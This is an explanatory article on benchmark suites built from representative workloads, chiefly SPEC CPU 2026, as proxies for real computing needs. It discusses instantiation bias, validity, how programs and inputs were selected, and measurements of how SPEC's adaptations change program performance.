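# Benchmark suites of representative workloads as proxies for real problems: SPEC CPU, BigBench, MLPerf and the limits of their validity

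## What a representative-workload benchmark is and why it can stand in for a problem

A computer benchmark is a test or set of tests used to compare the performance of different systems. Engineers use benchmarks to guide the design of processors and compilers, vendors advertise with the results, and buyers consult them. A representative-workload benchmark is a collection of programs, database queries or machine-learning models of the kind people already run, with fixed rules for running them. Its makers treat speed on the collection as a guide to speed on a far larger body of work. Other benchmarks start from a stated problem, such as solving a large system of linear equations. Many of the best-known benchmarks use representative workloads, including SPEC CPU, for processors; BigBench, for systems that analyse large bodies of business data; and MLPerf, for the hardware and software that train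 and run machine-learning models. BigBench is unrelated to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models.

Suppose a buyer must choose between two processors for machines that will stay in service for five years, and wants to know which one will run the company's future programs faster. The buyer cannot measure this directly, because some of those programs do not exist yet, and the buyer does not know which ones colleagues will install next year or how many hours each will run. "Faster" is also undefined until someone specifies the programs and their shares of the work, since one processor may be faster on a compression tool and slower on an ocean model. The company's future computing is the target here, and whatever the buyer measures in its place is a proxy.

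Programs the buyer already owns are easier to test, but only somewhat. In *Call for establishing benchmark science and engineering*, Zhan (2021), a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, traces the question back to about 1965, when Joslin, an early writer on computer evaluation, asked "how long will it take this system to process my workload". The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), the non-profit body behind SPEC CPU, still tells buyers that the ideal test is their own application with their own data, but that this is often impractical. The relevant part of the application may be hard to extract, the data may contain confidential information, and few buyers have access to a wide range of machines.

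A buyer can't measure in advance how a machine will perform over the next five years, but can measure how fast it runs a benchmark suite. A suite is a fixed set of workloads, each consisting of a program and its input, with rules for running them and reporting the results. The system under test consists of the processor, memory, compiler, libraries, operating system and settings, all of which affect the result. For SPEC CPU 2026, the current edition, SPEC supplies the source code and the tester supplies the compiler and the machine. The score compares each workload's running time with a reference machine's. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run one workload, a program that plays Othello, so a system that finishes the same work in 2,956 seconds gets a ratio of 12.70. SPEC averages these ratios across the suite into a single number. SPEC's rules describe a published result as an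 observation of performance on certain computationally intensive tasks, meaningful only with its conditions stated. Strictly, an integer speed score therefore describes only how fast one configured machine ran 13 programs, and the buyer has to infer from it how the machine will perform on their own work over the next five years.

Early benchmarks gave much weaker grounds for that inference. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation rated computers on typical basic tasks using vendors' own figures, without requiring anyone to run the tasks. Moving real applications between incompatible machines was expensive, so by 1969 Buchholz was arguing for synthetic programs, which imitate the behaviour of real software without doing its work. Whetstone (1976) mixed arithmetic and procedure calls in proportions meant to resemble scientific code, and Reinhold Weicker's Dhrystone (1984) did the same for integer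 code. Linpack was a kernel, a small computational core taken from real numerical software, and solved dense systems of linear equations. All of these were easy to port. But Dhrystone was only about a thousand bytes, so it could fit entirely in a processor's cache, and such programs were vulnerable to compiler tricks. Zablah, Sosa-Díaz and Garcia-Loureiro (2025), in *Relevance and Evolution of Benchmarking in Computer Systems*, attribute to Weicker's 1990 survey the warning that small synthetic programs rarely exercise memory realistically. SPEC's first suite, CPU89, released in 1989, instead used several real applications in C and Fortran. In a 1990 talk, *The SPEC and Perfect Club Benchmarks*, Saavedra-Barrera called the new suites a big improvement but denied that they were what users need to evaluate machines.

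### Zhan's argument

In *A BenchCouncil view on benchmarking emerging and future computing*, Zhan (2022) discusses what a suite of representative workloads is and what drawbacks it has. He starts from metrology, the science of measurement. Length and energy are inherent properties, which do not depend on the observer. He calls the speed of a computer at a task extrinsic, because it depends on how somebody has defined the problem and built a solution to it. Nobody can time an abstract problem until someone instantiates it by choosing an algorithm, writing code and compiling it for a particular machine, and each of those choices changes the measured time.

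The definition of the problem matters as much as the code, because a modest change to it can change which method performs best. Zhan gives the example of matrix multiplication. The classical task is to compute the product of two matrices exactly. Blalock and a colleague restated it as finding an approximation with as small an error as possible within a given time budget. This let them use a method that learns from data, which greatly outperformed the existing ones.

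From this Zhan builds a definition of a benchmark with four branches.

- A benchmark may define a problem, explicitly or implicitly. TPC-C does so explicitly for transaction-processing databases; ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, does so implicitly through its data.
- It may instantiate a problem, which means supplying a concrete case of it. Zhan's example comes from finance, where a representative set of underlying data yields a reference rate such as Libor.
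- It may instantiate "state-of-the-practice" solutions, the ones people currently use, and let them serve as the proxy for the problem.
- It may be a measurement standard. Linpack fixes the problem (Ax = b, with n unknowns), the method (LU factorization with partial pivoting) and the amount of work (2n³/3 + 2n² floating-point operations), so that only the time remains to be found.

Zhan classes SPEC CPU, BigBench and MLPerf as proxies because none of them explicitly defines the problem it is for. The classification fits SPEC CPU best. It fits MLPerf less well, because MLPerf sets an accuracy that a system must reach before its speed counts, which partly defines a problem.

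Zhan gives two reasons for using a proxy. The first is that the problem may be too difficult to define. "General-purpose computing" has no agreed inputs and outputs. Most attempts to define even a single member of SPEC CPU 2026 would fail. The source files for the suite's version of the GCC compiler run to 3.8 million lines, and specifying what an optimizing compiler should produce, precisely enough to judge rival solutions, would be a research programme in itself. The second reason applies even when a definition exists. A definition is abstract, and a working program fills in details that it leaves open, such as the layout of the data in memory or the order in which the code visits it. Hardware speed depends heavily on those details.

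Benchmarks built from representative workloads are subject to what Zhan calls instantiation bias. Turning a mathematical problem into a running program involves choices at several layers: the algorithm, the compiler's intermediate form, the instruction set and the internal design of the processor. Each layer multiplies the possibilities, so any one program is only one of an enormous number of possible solutions. People tend to stay close to the solutions they know because they already have the tools and the code, a tendency Zhan calls "technology inertia". A benchmark made of current solutions therefore measures this familiar range of solutions, but its users may take the result for a measurement of the problem.

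A case from his 2021 article shows how large the error can be. In 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore quantum computer had finished a sampling task in 200 seconds. It estimated that Summit, a leading conventional supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task, but that estimate applied to only one way of solving it. Two years later a team completed the task in 304 seconds on a Sunway supercomputer, also a conventional machine, by using a better algorithm and fitting the computation better to the hardware.

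Zhan writes that SPEC CPU is severely biased towards the dominant processor architecture, towards high-performance languages like C, and towards desktop and high-performance computing. His criticism predates the 2026 edition and applies to it unevenly. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU*, confirm that the suites contain only natively compiled C, C++ and Fortran. The suites leave out Java, Python and similar languages because just-in-time compilation makes run times vary too much, though they include the Python interpreter as a C program. Madhav, Lee and colleagues have a better answer on architecture, because the committee removes hand-written assembly code and checks every program on x86, ARM, POWER and RISC-V machines. This reduces the advantage of any one instruction set, but it cannot remove a subtler bias, because all the programs were developed on conventional processors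 and written to suit them. Zhan cites Matsuoka and colleagues for the related concern that benchmarks abstracted from old scientific codes can trap designers into considering only machines that resemble the old ones.

### Stating the problem and leaving the solution free

In 1991, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried the alternative, a "paper and pencil" benchmark. They had to choose among new highly parallel supercomputers that vendors and even some scientists had hyped. Linpack did not resemble most of NASA's applications, and moving a full application to each new machine took too much work. *The NAS Parallel Benchmarks* (Bailey, Barton and colleagues, 1993) specifies eight problems in writing, in enough detail that each has a unique solution anyone can check. The implementer chooses the data structures, how to allocate processors and use memory, and, as far as the specification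 permits, the algorithm. NASA also distributed sample programs, but only as aids.

The Problem Based Benchmark Suite (PBBS) extends the idea to mostly non-numerical tasks, such as searching graphs and processing text. Shun, Blelloch and colleagues introduced it in a 2012 paper of the same name. For each problem, they describe the valid inputs and the corresponding valid outputs, but leave the algorithm, programming language and machine open.

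A sorting benchmark made from existing code specifies a program to run, such as a particular quicksort, while a problem-based benchmark specifies only the inputs to sort and the result required. *The Problem-Based Benchmark Suite (PBBS), V2* (Anderson, Blelloch and colleagues, 2022), which describes the current suite, defines the task as taking a sequence and a rule for comparing two elements, and returning the same elements in order. The suite supplies the inputs (uniform, exponentially distributed and nearly sorted numbers, pairs of numbers, and strings) and a program that checks the output. It also includes six sorting programs, one of which is quicksort. Sometimes one algorithm dominates, but the best choice can also depend on the input.

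The choice of program can greatly change a benchmark's result. Shun and colleagues timed a serial sort and a parallel sample sort on a 40-core machine, averaging over several sequences of ten million items. The serial sort took 2.85 seconds and the parallel sort took 0.066 seconds. A benchmark consisting of the serial sort would have left 39 cores unused and made the machine look about 43 times slower at sorting than it is, a factor that measures the benchmark's instantiation bias.

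If implementers may solve a problem any way they like, the result reflects the skill and patience of the programmers as well as the merits of the machine. Bailey and colleagues therefore banned most assembly language, on the ground that results would otherwise depend on the programming resources of the organisation doing the benchmarking. Specifying only inputs and outputs also leaves loopholes, so the list of prohibited solutions tends to grow. One of the NAS problems asks for repeated multiplication by a large, sparse matrix, which the specification builds from random vectors. After publication, somebody noticed that a program could keep the vectors and reorganise the multiplication to avoid much of the communication between processors that the problem was meant to test. Bailey's later account of the suite, *The NAS Parallel Benchmarks* (2009), reports that the rules now disallow this.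 The online documentation for PBBS, cmuparlay's *The PBBS Benchmark Suite (V2)*, similarly prohibits sorting a graph's edges by weight before timing starts, because that would make finding a minimum spanning tree much faster.

Problem-based suites also cover a narrow range of problems. Shun and colleagues chose problems with checkable outputs and reasonably simple efficient solutions, which includes sorting but excludes compiling C. Their own base programs are all under 500 lines. A clear specification also doesn't guarantee that a problem resembles real work. The three simulated applications in the NAS set solve a synthetic fluid-dynamics problem, and Bailey lists six ways it differs from a real one, including the lack of turbulence modelling and realistic boundaries.

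So which design is better depends on who is using the benchmark. Someone who installs commercial software gets whichever sorting routine the vendor shipped and will never replace it with the best one for the machine, so "run this quicksort" may be the more informative test for them. An architect designing a machine for large-scale sorting should want the open problem. The size of the instantiation bias therefore depends on what the suite is meant to represent, although Zhan writes of the bias as if it were a defect of the suite alone. Existing programs are a much less biased sample of what people will run next year than of all possible solutions.

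### What a proxy needs

That defence works only if somebody has stated the target. A proxy also needs evidence that systems which do better on it do better on the target. Drawing programs from real use provides neither a stated target nor that evidence.

The makers of SPEC CPU sometimes write as though taking benchmarks from real software made them representative. Madhav and colleagues say that their preference for production software ensures that the performance characteristics they measure are representative of genuine computational workloads. Using real programs does help, because the synthetic benchmarks of the 1970s and 1980s could be wholly unlike any real program. But a buyer needs to know whether the mix of programs is representative, not just each program. Fifty-two benchmarks from real software can still be a poor sample of what a given company runs, or of what the world runs, just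 as fifty-two real people can be a poor sample of an electorate. (The programs are also slightly modified. To get identical output everywhere, the committee replaces the standard C++ sorting routine with a stable variant, so even the sort may differ from the one that users run.) A guidance table in SPEC's documentation has the same gap. It lists the objection "How do you know that it is representative?" against a benchmark built from low-level operations, and recommends benchmarks derived from real applications instead, but knowing where a benchmark came from doesn't establish which workloads it resembles.

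Madhav and colleagues sidestep the demand for a target by comparing SPEC CPU to a tape measure, whose user decides what to measure. This is a fair reply to critics who thought that SPEC forces particular compiler settings on everyone, since most users run the suites for their own research and never submit an official score. But the analogy fails to explain what a score means, for the reason Zhan gives. A table has a length whether or not anyone measures it, while a processor has a speed only on some program, and the suite's makers chose the programs.

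A stated target would look more like the plan of an opinion poll, which specifies a population, a procedure for sampling it and a margin of error. *Evaluatology* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark as a simplified and sampled version of the conditions in which people really use a system. It criticizes most benchmarks for setting no limit on how far a result may stray from the true value and for giving no confidence level. The population can also be very large. In 2021 Zhan asked how anyone was supposed to infer the representative workloads of the mobile phone market from the 6.8 million apps then in the leading app stores. No suite discussed here was drawn by random sampling from a list of that kind.

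SPEC's guidance to buyers is more cautious than its publicity. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, Silber-Chaussumier, writing as committee chair, presents the suites to procurement teams as a trusted measure of real-world performance, but SPEC's documentation says a standard benchmark cannot replace tests of the buyer's own application. SPEC's glossary gives a reason for this caution. A fair comparison of systems needs a fixed test so that every machine does comparable work, but finding out what size of machine a particular user needs requires a test adapted to that user. These aims often conflict, and SPEC chose to prioritize comparison.

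Doubts about a suite come in three kinds, each requiring different evidence. One concerns construct validity, whether a score measures the property it is said to measure. SPEC gives an example of failure in which a benchmark runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. Compilers may delete work that does not affect the output, so a compiler that deletes the loop appears to be a billion times faster than one that does not. The benchmark is labeled a test of execution speed, but it detects whether the compiler removes a useless loop.

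Content validity is how well the workloads cover the target. SPEC CPU has poor content validity for a bank whose servers run Java, because the suite contains no Java. The bank can learn this from the list of programs, without timing anything. The suite may still suit a laboratory that runs Fortran models of the atmosphere.

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast performance on the target, and establishing it requires measuring both. If the target is programs that do not exist yet, even a rough test has to wait until such programs are written. When SPEC prepared the 2026 suites, it ran the same machines on the 2017 suites and on pre-release versions of the new ones. For someone relying on a 2017 score, the 2026 workloads were some of those future programs. Machines that did well on the old suites often did well on the new, but SPEC calls the correlation "far from perfect". SPEC did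 not publish the systems or the values, and it changed the run rules and the calculation of the scores along with the programs, so the comparison gives no clean estimate of how far a 2017 score would have misled a buyer. Still, both sets of suites came largely from real applications chosen by the same organisation, and they ranked machines differently, so drawing workloads from real use is not enough to ensure predictive validity.

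## Choosing programs from real use: SPEC CPU

SPEC released the 2026 edition of SPEC CPU on 5 May 2026, after six years of work. It has 52 workloads, which SPEC calls benchmarks, up from 43 in the 2017 edition. SPEC (2026) reports in its release announcement that the committee evaluated more than 70 candidate applications and kept 38. Fourteen of the 38 appear in two versions, for a total of 52. What a buyer can infer from the suites about other programs depends on how the committee chose these applications.

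### What the four suites measure

SPEC divides the 52 benchmarks into four suites, each with its own score.

| Suite | Benchmarks | How they run | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECspeed Integer | 13 | One copy; nine can use several threads or processes | Compilers, audio compression, protein search |
| SPECspeed Floating Point | 13 | One copy; all can use several threads | Solar physics, molecular dynamics |
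| SPECrate Integer | 14 | Many single-threaded copies at once | Python interpreter, SQLite database, chess |
| SPECrate Floating Point | 12 | Many single-threaded copies at once | Flight dynamics, colour management for film |

Integer programs mostly handle whole numbers, text and memory addresses, while floating-point programs do arithmetic on fractional numbers, as physics simulations do. From 2000, SPEC put a program in the floating-point group if more than 10% of the instructions it executed were floating-point, and in the integer group if fewer than 1% were. Many candidates for the 2026 suite fell in between, so the committee placed them case by case, according to each program's main purpose and its reputation among its users. Madhav and colleagues say that the division now corresponds loosely to the one between cloud computing and high-performance computing.

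A speed score measures how quickly one job finishes. A rate score measures throughput. The tester chooses how many copies of a program to run at once, and the ratio is the number of copies times the reference machine's time, divided by the elapsed time. In SPEC's example, the reference machine took 638 seconds to run one copy of the Othello program, and another machine ran four copies in 294.95 seconds, so its ratio is 4 × 638/294.95, or 8.65. A machine with many slow cores can therefore score well on rate and badly on speed.

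In a rate run, every copy executes the same program at the same time, which few real servers do. A cloud machine usually runs different customers' programs together, and these compete for its caches and memory in ways that identical copies may not. The 2026 edition adds a mode called Rolling Round-Robin, in which each core starts at a different place in the program list and runs them all. The mode is only an exhibition for now, because researchers have not agreed how to score it.

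### The search for candidates

From February 2020 to March 2023, SPEC invited outsiders to propose programs. *Searching for Workloads* (Bucek, 2021), written when Bucek chaired the committee, explains that SPEC wanted to represent work done beyond its own membership. In its official rules, SPEC asked for programs that had real users, were state of the art in their field and spent their time computing. The programs also had to run on several kinds of machine and follow a reasonably predictable path through their code.

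After the legal paperwork, the submitter had to make the program work inside SPEC's test framework, supply an input that kept it running for at least a minute, and get valid answers on both Windows and a Unix-like system. The submitter then provided a short test input, a medium-sized training input and one or two full-sized inputs. SPEC checked that the program spent at least 95% of its time computing. Programs that passed these steps were tested on many more systems, with the submitter helping to fix any problems, and then went to two committees for approval. A submitter could earn up to $9,000 along the way, and SPEC could drop a program at any point at its sole discretion.

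The search produced 33 candidates. Of these, 29 got through initial porting and the definition of their inputs, and 24 reached the final suites. The other 14 of the 38 applications therefore came by other routes, such as the committee's own research and the 2017 edition. SPEC gave the programs it kept from 2017 new inputs, newer source code or both. About three-quarters of the outside candidates were accepted, compared with fewer than two-fifths of the other candidates. This may overstate the success rate of outside candidates, because the 33 may not include proposals that SPEC rejected at the start. The technology site ServeTheHome notes that SPEC has dropped Perl, the x264 video encoder and the Blender animation program since 2017, and that its additions include Python, SQLite and the FLAC audio codec.

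### What ruled a candidate out

The committee's first requirement was that every machine should do the same work. HiGHS, an open-source solver for linear programming, did not meet this requirement because different machines can take different shortcuts to the same solution. The committee consulted the solver's community and concluded that only a trivial problem would guarantee equal work, so it left HiGHS out. It also rejected programs that behaved too differently after it removed their machine-specific code, which is why the suites contain no language-model inference engine.

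Other candidates failed for more practical reasons. Some were unfinished, and some had code that the committee could not expect to maintain for the life of the suite. Programs that read and wrote many files were unsuitable because their scores would partly measure the disk. This was one of the problems with Opus, a widely used audio codec, which processed sound so quickly that the processor had to wait for data when many copies were running. The committee also disfavoured programs that spend nearly all their time in a few functions, since a compiler writer could speed up those functions without helping any other software. It scrutinised anything that looked tuned in advance for one member's processors. It turned down a small benchmark inspired by financial services, partly because SPEC dislikes custom benchmarks written by its own members.

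Most of these rules exist to make the measurement fair and repeatable, but they can make the suites less representative. Plenty of real software waits on disks, and plenty spends most of its time in one loop. The exclusions make sense for a test of processors, memory and compilers, but they leave the suites representing something closer to portable, repeatable, compute-bound programs whose source code SPEC may legally distribute than to general-purpose computing as a whole.

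### Three decisions

The committee had four good data-compression programs to choose from: xz, brotli, 7-zip and zstd. They behaved so similarly that running all four would have added little information. The committee put zstd in the integer rate suite because so much other software uses it, including the Linux kernel. It put xz in the integer speed suite because no other candidate had a multithreaded version.

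This pruning helps an engineer looking for bottlenecks, since four programs with the same bottleneck take longer to run and reveal little more than one. For a buyer, it means that the score doesn't weight programs by how much they are used. If compression took up a fifth of the buyer's processor time, a proportional sample would give it a fifth of the weight, even if the work was repetitive. In the integer rate suite each program has equal weight in the average, so compression gets a fourteenth. The same suite contains two compilers, two network simulators, three tools for designing or simulating computer hardware, and two board-game programs. The board games, chess and Othello, get a seventh of the weight, which is almost certainly more than their share of the world's integer computing. The committee presumably kept these similar programs because they behave differently on hardware, though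 Madhav and colleagues do not say so.

The second case was a key-value store, a database that looks up each record by a single key. The committee adapted one, which it does not name, and it reached the final stages of selection. In testing, the program used an abnormal amount of memory bandwidth and decompressed data redundantly, and the committee decided that it did not resemble the same software in real deployments. Several other configurations did not fix the problem, and time ran out.

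Dropping it left SQLite as the only database in the suites, a serious gap for anyone who runs a data centre. Keeping it would have been worse, because buyers would not have known that a program with a familiar name was behaving strangely, whereas they can see from the list that key-value stores are missing. The decision also shows that the committee can check a benchmark against real use when the target is one known application, which nobody can do for "general-purpose computing".

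Third, the committee declined a proposal to include the NAS kernels, the problems that NASA researchers set for parallel supercomputers in 1991. Its reasons were that the kernels were more than thirty years old and that it preferred modern, actively maintained code. Their small size cannot have been decisive, because the suites include TeaLeaf, a "mini-application" of about 5,000 lines. The suites also include Graph500, which was already a benchmark before SPEC adopted it.

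A program's age is also weaker evidence against it than it may seem. Smith (2007), in *Workloads (Creation and Use)*, argued that people write programs and people change slowly. He cited evidence that programs in different languages, written for different machines, share many characteristics. Finding out whether the kernels still behave like current scientific software requires measurement. A better reason for caution, also from Smith, is that vendors tune their systems to well-known benchmarks, and the results then no longer predict performance on code that nobody has tuned for.

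### Choosing the inputs

Eeckhout, Vandierendonck and De Bosschere point out in *Workload Design* that a suite's makers have to choose inputs as well as programs, because a program does nothing without input. SPEC's founders had learned this from experience. John Mashey, one of the founders, recalled in a talk that before SPEC existed, rival companies were all testing their machines with the GCC compiler but giving it different inputs, so each had to run everything again to compare results (Church and Alonso, 2024, *Emerging trends*).

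Some programs are more sensitive to their input than others. *The Alberta Workloads for the SPEC CPU2017 Benchmark Suite* describes extra inputs that researchers at the University of Alberta wrote for the 2017 programs. GCC behaved much the same on all of them. The ray tracer povray behaved very differently from one input to the next, yet SPEC's own training input for it was nearly identical to the scored input in the rate suite. This similarity matters because some compilers can optimise a program based on how it runs on its training input. If the scored input is almost the same, the compiler is in effect optimising the program for the input it will be scored on.

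For CPU 2026, the committee relied on the programs' authors and users to suggest typical data, and it gave more of the programs several inputs. Several inputs exercise more of the code and make a benchmark harder to game, because a trick that speeds up one input may do nothing for the others. The speed version of the network simulator ns-3 has seven inputs. On the third, the processor much more often fails to find an address in its table of recent address translations, and performance drops. The committee recorded which blocks of code ran during each stretch of execution, and it could drop an input whose pattern nearly matched another's.

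A few well-chosen inputs may be enough. In *Selecting representative benchmark inputs for exploring microprocessor design spaces*, Breughe and Eeckhout (2013) used as few as three inputs to find the best of a set of possible processor designs, judged by energy use and delay together. But combining inputs hides differences between them. Some inputs to the code checker cppcheck keep the processor core busy while others leave it waiting for memory, so the program's single reported time describes neither kind well. The chosen inputs also execute only a small part of the larger programs: about 326,000 of GCC's 3.8 million lines and 56,000 of the Python interpreter's 747,000, though the totals include comments and blank lines.

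The equal-work rule sometimes determines a program's input. MiniZinc, which was included in the suite, unlike HiGHS, solves problems such as timetabling by searching for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The committee gave it only problems with no solution, so that every machine must search every possibility. Most people who run such a solver presumably want a solution, and a search that stops at the first one may stress the machine differently.

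### If the software is mostly Python or Java

SPEC CPU includes only compiled C, C++ and Fortran programs. Under the rules of the search, Java programs were unlikely to be accepted because SPEC has separate Java benchmarks, which are a better starting point for a company that runs Java. A machine that runs C++ programs fast may well run Java fast too, since both depend on the same caches and memory, but the SPEC CPU score alone cannot show how closely the two are related.

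The suite is more confusing for Python users, because its list of benchmarks includes Python. According to SPEC's documentation, *714.cpython_r* runs version 3.12 of the standard interpreter on a single thread, executing two scripts through three command lines. One script reads files that describe neural networks and reports the number and size of their layers. The other generates DNA sequences and counts the short patterns in them. SPEC built the interpreter to handle only pure Python.

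Unlike the benchmark, a typical Python web service answers many requests at once, waits for a database and hands much of its heavy work to C libraries. The benchmark is also only one of 14 programs in the integer rate suite and is not in the speed suite. So a company whose software is mostly Python services should look at the ratio for this one benchmark and give the overall score little weight. It could also run pyperformance, which PyPI's *Python benchmark suite* page describes as focused on real-world benchmarks, using whole applications where possible. Neither replaces testing the company's own service with a realistic load of requests.

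### No list to sample from

A pollster draws names at random from a list of the population, called a sampling frame. Church and Alonso observe that the operator of a search engine can similarly sample the log of past queries. A general-purpose processor has no such log, because its makers sell it to people who will run programs the makers have never seen. Without a frame, nobody can calculate how likely any program was to enter the suite, or how far the 38 chosen applications differ from all the others.

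Mashey (2004), in *War of the Benchmark Means*, distinguishes two approaches. Owners of a very large computer, or of many computers, can record which programs run and what share of the time each takes, then test machines on that known workload, though this takes years. Everyone else has to treat a suite as a sample from some population of programs, and should report how uncertain the estimate is. This second approach requires representative programs and inputs, a large enough sample, and ratios between machines that vary little from one input to another. Each SPEC CPU suite has only 12 to 14 programs. A committee picked them, but the usual formula for the margin of error around their average assumes a random sample.

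The choice of programs can greatly affect how machines compare. Smith reports a case in which switching benchmarks changed the speed ratio between two cheap workstations more than 4.2-fold. With that much variation, replacing a few programs could reverse the ranking of two closely matched machines.

The committee chooses programs by judgment. Henning (2000), in *SPEC CPU2000*, gives an insider's account of how members voted on programs for an earlier edition. A program tended to win votes if it had many users, solved an interesting problem or added variety, and to lose them if it was hard to port or resembled another candidate. Members could weigh these points differently. SPEC defends this process by citing its open search, the advice it receives from authors and users, and the competition between committee members.

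The open search supplied 24 of the 38 applications, which is a good answer to the charge that insiders choose only what they already know. But people who volunteer a program are not a random sample of people who use programs. A submitter needed the right to let SPEC distribute the code, and enough free time to port and repair it for at most $9,000. Companies and employees of SPEC's member companies could not enter. Those terms suited universities and open-source projects, but they made it almost impossible to submit a bank's pricing system or a retailer's stock-control software, however many processors it ran on.

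A program's authors and users can say which inputs are typical for it, which answers much of the objection as it applies to inputs, but they can't say how much weight the program should have in the suite. The developers of an ocean model, for example, know what oceanographers simulate, but they have no special knowledge of how much of the world's computing goes to ocean models compared with compilers.

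Rivalry among SPEC's members helps keep any one of them from biasing the choice of programs. When a journalist asked whether SPEC had set foxes to guard the henhouse, Mashey replied that nobody is better than a fox at "keeping other foxes from eating the hens". Henning admits that members are tempted to vote for programs that suit their employers, but argues that they usually cannot tell which programs those are because they lack access to competitors' unreleased processors and compilers. He also argues that open lobbying for a favourite would backfire.

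This is a credible defence against one company tilting the suite in its own favour, but not against a blind spot that all the members share. The committee members that SPEC lists are AMD, Ampere, Arm, Dell, HPE, IBM, IEIT, Intel, NVIDIA, Oracle and SiFive, nearly all best known for designing processors or selling computers. Amazon, Google and Meta, which operate some of the world's largest collections of servers, are not on the list. The suite could therefore be fair to every vendor and still neglect some common kind of software. If all eleven companies underrate that software, none gains an advantage, so none has a competitive reason to object.

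## Adapting real applications and measuring what changes

After choosing a program, the committee has to alter it, because most real software makes a poor test as it stands. A program may draw random numbers, read the clock or use instructions that only one maker's processors have, so two machines could do different amounts of work and give different answers. Madhav and colleagues compare the alterations to moving an organism from its native habitat into a laboratory, where organisms sometimes behave differently. In August 2026, two engineers at Ampere Computing, which designs Arm-based processors, published measurements of how much SPEC's alterations change the programs' speed.

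### What SPEC changes

SPEC wants every machine to do the same work and produce the same output, within a set tolerance. Programs that take random numbers from the operating system or the hardware follow a different path on each run, so SPEC gives them a generator that always repeats the same sequence. It also removes calls that read the clock or the system's settings. Such calls can measurably slow a program. HiGHS, the linear-programming solver that SPEC eventually rejected, ran 4% faster once SPEC's developers disabled its internal timing.

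The most drastic change is often removing code written for one kind of processor. Programmers who need speed write critical loops in assembly language or with intrinsics, which are commands in C or C++ for specific processor instructions. SPEC replaces this code with ordinary C, C++ or Fortran so that the benchmark favours no architecture and will compile on future machines.

SPEC also removes language extensions that only some compilers accept, and removing even a small one can change the code a compiler generates. The chess engine Stockfish multiplies large numbers using a 128-bit integer type that is not part of standard C++, so SPEC substitutes portable code. According to jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026), a technical blogger's tests on an Intel i9-14900K, the GCC 14 compiler handles the original code efficiently but turns the substitute into a less efficient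 calculation on 32-bit halves. LLVM 22 compiles the substitute to a single multiply instruction.

To keep disk speed from affecting the scores, SPEC aims for programs to spend at least 95% of their running time in user code (the program itself rather than the operating system), with exceptions for a few common library functions such as memory allocation. To reach this target, the developers trim input and output files, combine many small writes into a few large ones, and delete commands that force the program to send its output immediately.

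Many programs also use locks, which stop two threads from changing the same data at once. Each copy in a rate run has only one thread and doesn't need them, so SPEC removes the locks from the rate versions and keeps them in the multithreaded speed versions.

Finally, SPEC checks the output of every run against reference answers. As SPEC points out, a program that hits an error might finish twice as fast because it never attempted half the work. The check is hard to design because processors and compilers can round fractional numbers differently. Gmsh, one of the floating-point programs, divides a shape into small cells for engineering simulations. In *Verifying results across architectures, for SPEC benchmarking*, a SPEC developer asked Gmsh's developers for help after getting slightly different meshes from Arm and x86 machines with the same input. The SPEC developer had compared pictures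 of the meshes, found them 90% similar pixel by pixel, and wondered whether that was good enough.

### Making every machine do equal work

Two machines can reach the same answer after different amounts of work, so matching outputs are not sufficient. Gmsh originally had an adaptive phase, which refined the mesh in repeated rounds. The number of rounds could vary by 30% depending on compiler settings, the instruction set and details of floating-point arithmetic. A machine that happened to need fewer rounds would have looked faster even if it ran each round no faster. The committee switched off the adaptive phase and kept the rest of the program.

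It could not do the same for HiGHS, because the program's purpose is to search for the best solution, and several solutions are often equally good. MiniZinc was accepted because its inputs have no solution, so no machine can finish early by happening to find one.

Chess players can run Stockfish on many threads, but the order in which the threads finish varies, and this changes which moves the program examines next. *706.stockfish_r*, SPEC's documentation for the benchmark, says that users of parallel versions sometimes get a different "best" move from one run to the next. SPEC therefore runs the benchmark on a single thread.

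The equal-work rule lets a tester say that one machine did the same job faster than another. But the people who use these programs care only about how long an answer takes. If one processor's arithmetic consistently reached good meshes in fewer rounds, its owners would benefit, but SPEC's version of Gmsh would not show it. Such a difference is more likely to be luck that changes with every new shape, though, and averaging it out would take many more inputs. For programs that run only a few minutes each, removing the variation is the better choice.

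### How much the changes alter performance

Al-Otoom and Madhav (2026), in *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU®2026*, set out to compare all 26 rate programs with the applications they came from. For almost every program, they used GCC 15.2 at the same optimisation level to compile both the source code that SPEC had started with and the version that SPEC released. They ran both versions with SPEC's inputs on a 192-core AmpereOne machine and checked the original's output against SPEC's reference answers. They ran each program first as a single copy and then as 192 copies at once.

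They could compare only 23 programs. With one copy running, 16 of the 23 SPEC versions ran within 10% of the original's speed, and 12 of those were within 5%. With 192 copies, 17 were within 10%, but some of the others differed from the original by much more than they had with one copy. The table gives every program that fell outside 10% in either test. A ratio of 0.615 means SPEC's version ran at 61.5% of the original's speed, so it took about 63% longer.

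| Program | One copy | 192 copies | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 0.615 | 0.755 | Intrinsics removed |
| astcenc (image compression) | 0.642 | 0.643 | Intrinsics removed |
| SQLite (database) | 1.442 | 1.309 | Different floating-point type |
| nest (brain simulation) | 1.179 | 1.052 | New random-number generator, less threading overhead |
| femflow (fluid dynamics) | 1.176 | 1.077 | Locks removed |
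| GCC (compiler) | 1.140 | 1.031 | Less time in the operating system |
| gem5 (processor simulation) | 1.113 | 1.378 | Less output written |
| LLVM (compiler) | 1.076 | 1.361 | Less output written |
| ntest (Othello) | 1.032 | 1.711 | Less frequent output |

The difference in speed between an original program and SPEC's version is a poor measure of how much realism the program has lost. The original ntest sent its output to the operating system after every character, while SPEC's version does so once per board, which cuts the number of writes a hundredfold. With 192 copies running, the original spent so long writing output that SPEC's version was 71% faster. But people usually give ntest one board at a time, while SPEC's input has thousands. SPEC's choice of input created the bottleneck, and removing it probably brought the benchmark closer to ordinary use.

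The gains for LLVM and gem5 are harder to judge. SPEC's version of LLVM computes a checksum of its output in memory, while the original writes the full text to disk. People who compile software need the compiled file, so the benchmark leaves out work that a server building many programs at once has to do. The original gem5 wrote large configuration files on every run. SPEC did not need them to check the answers, but some users may need them.

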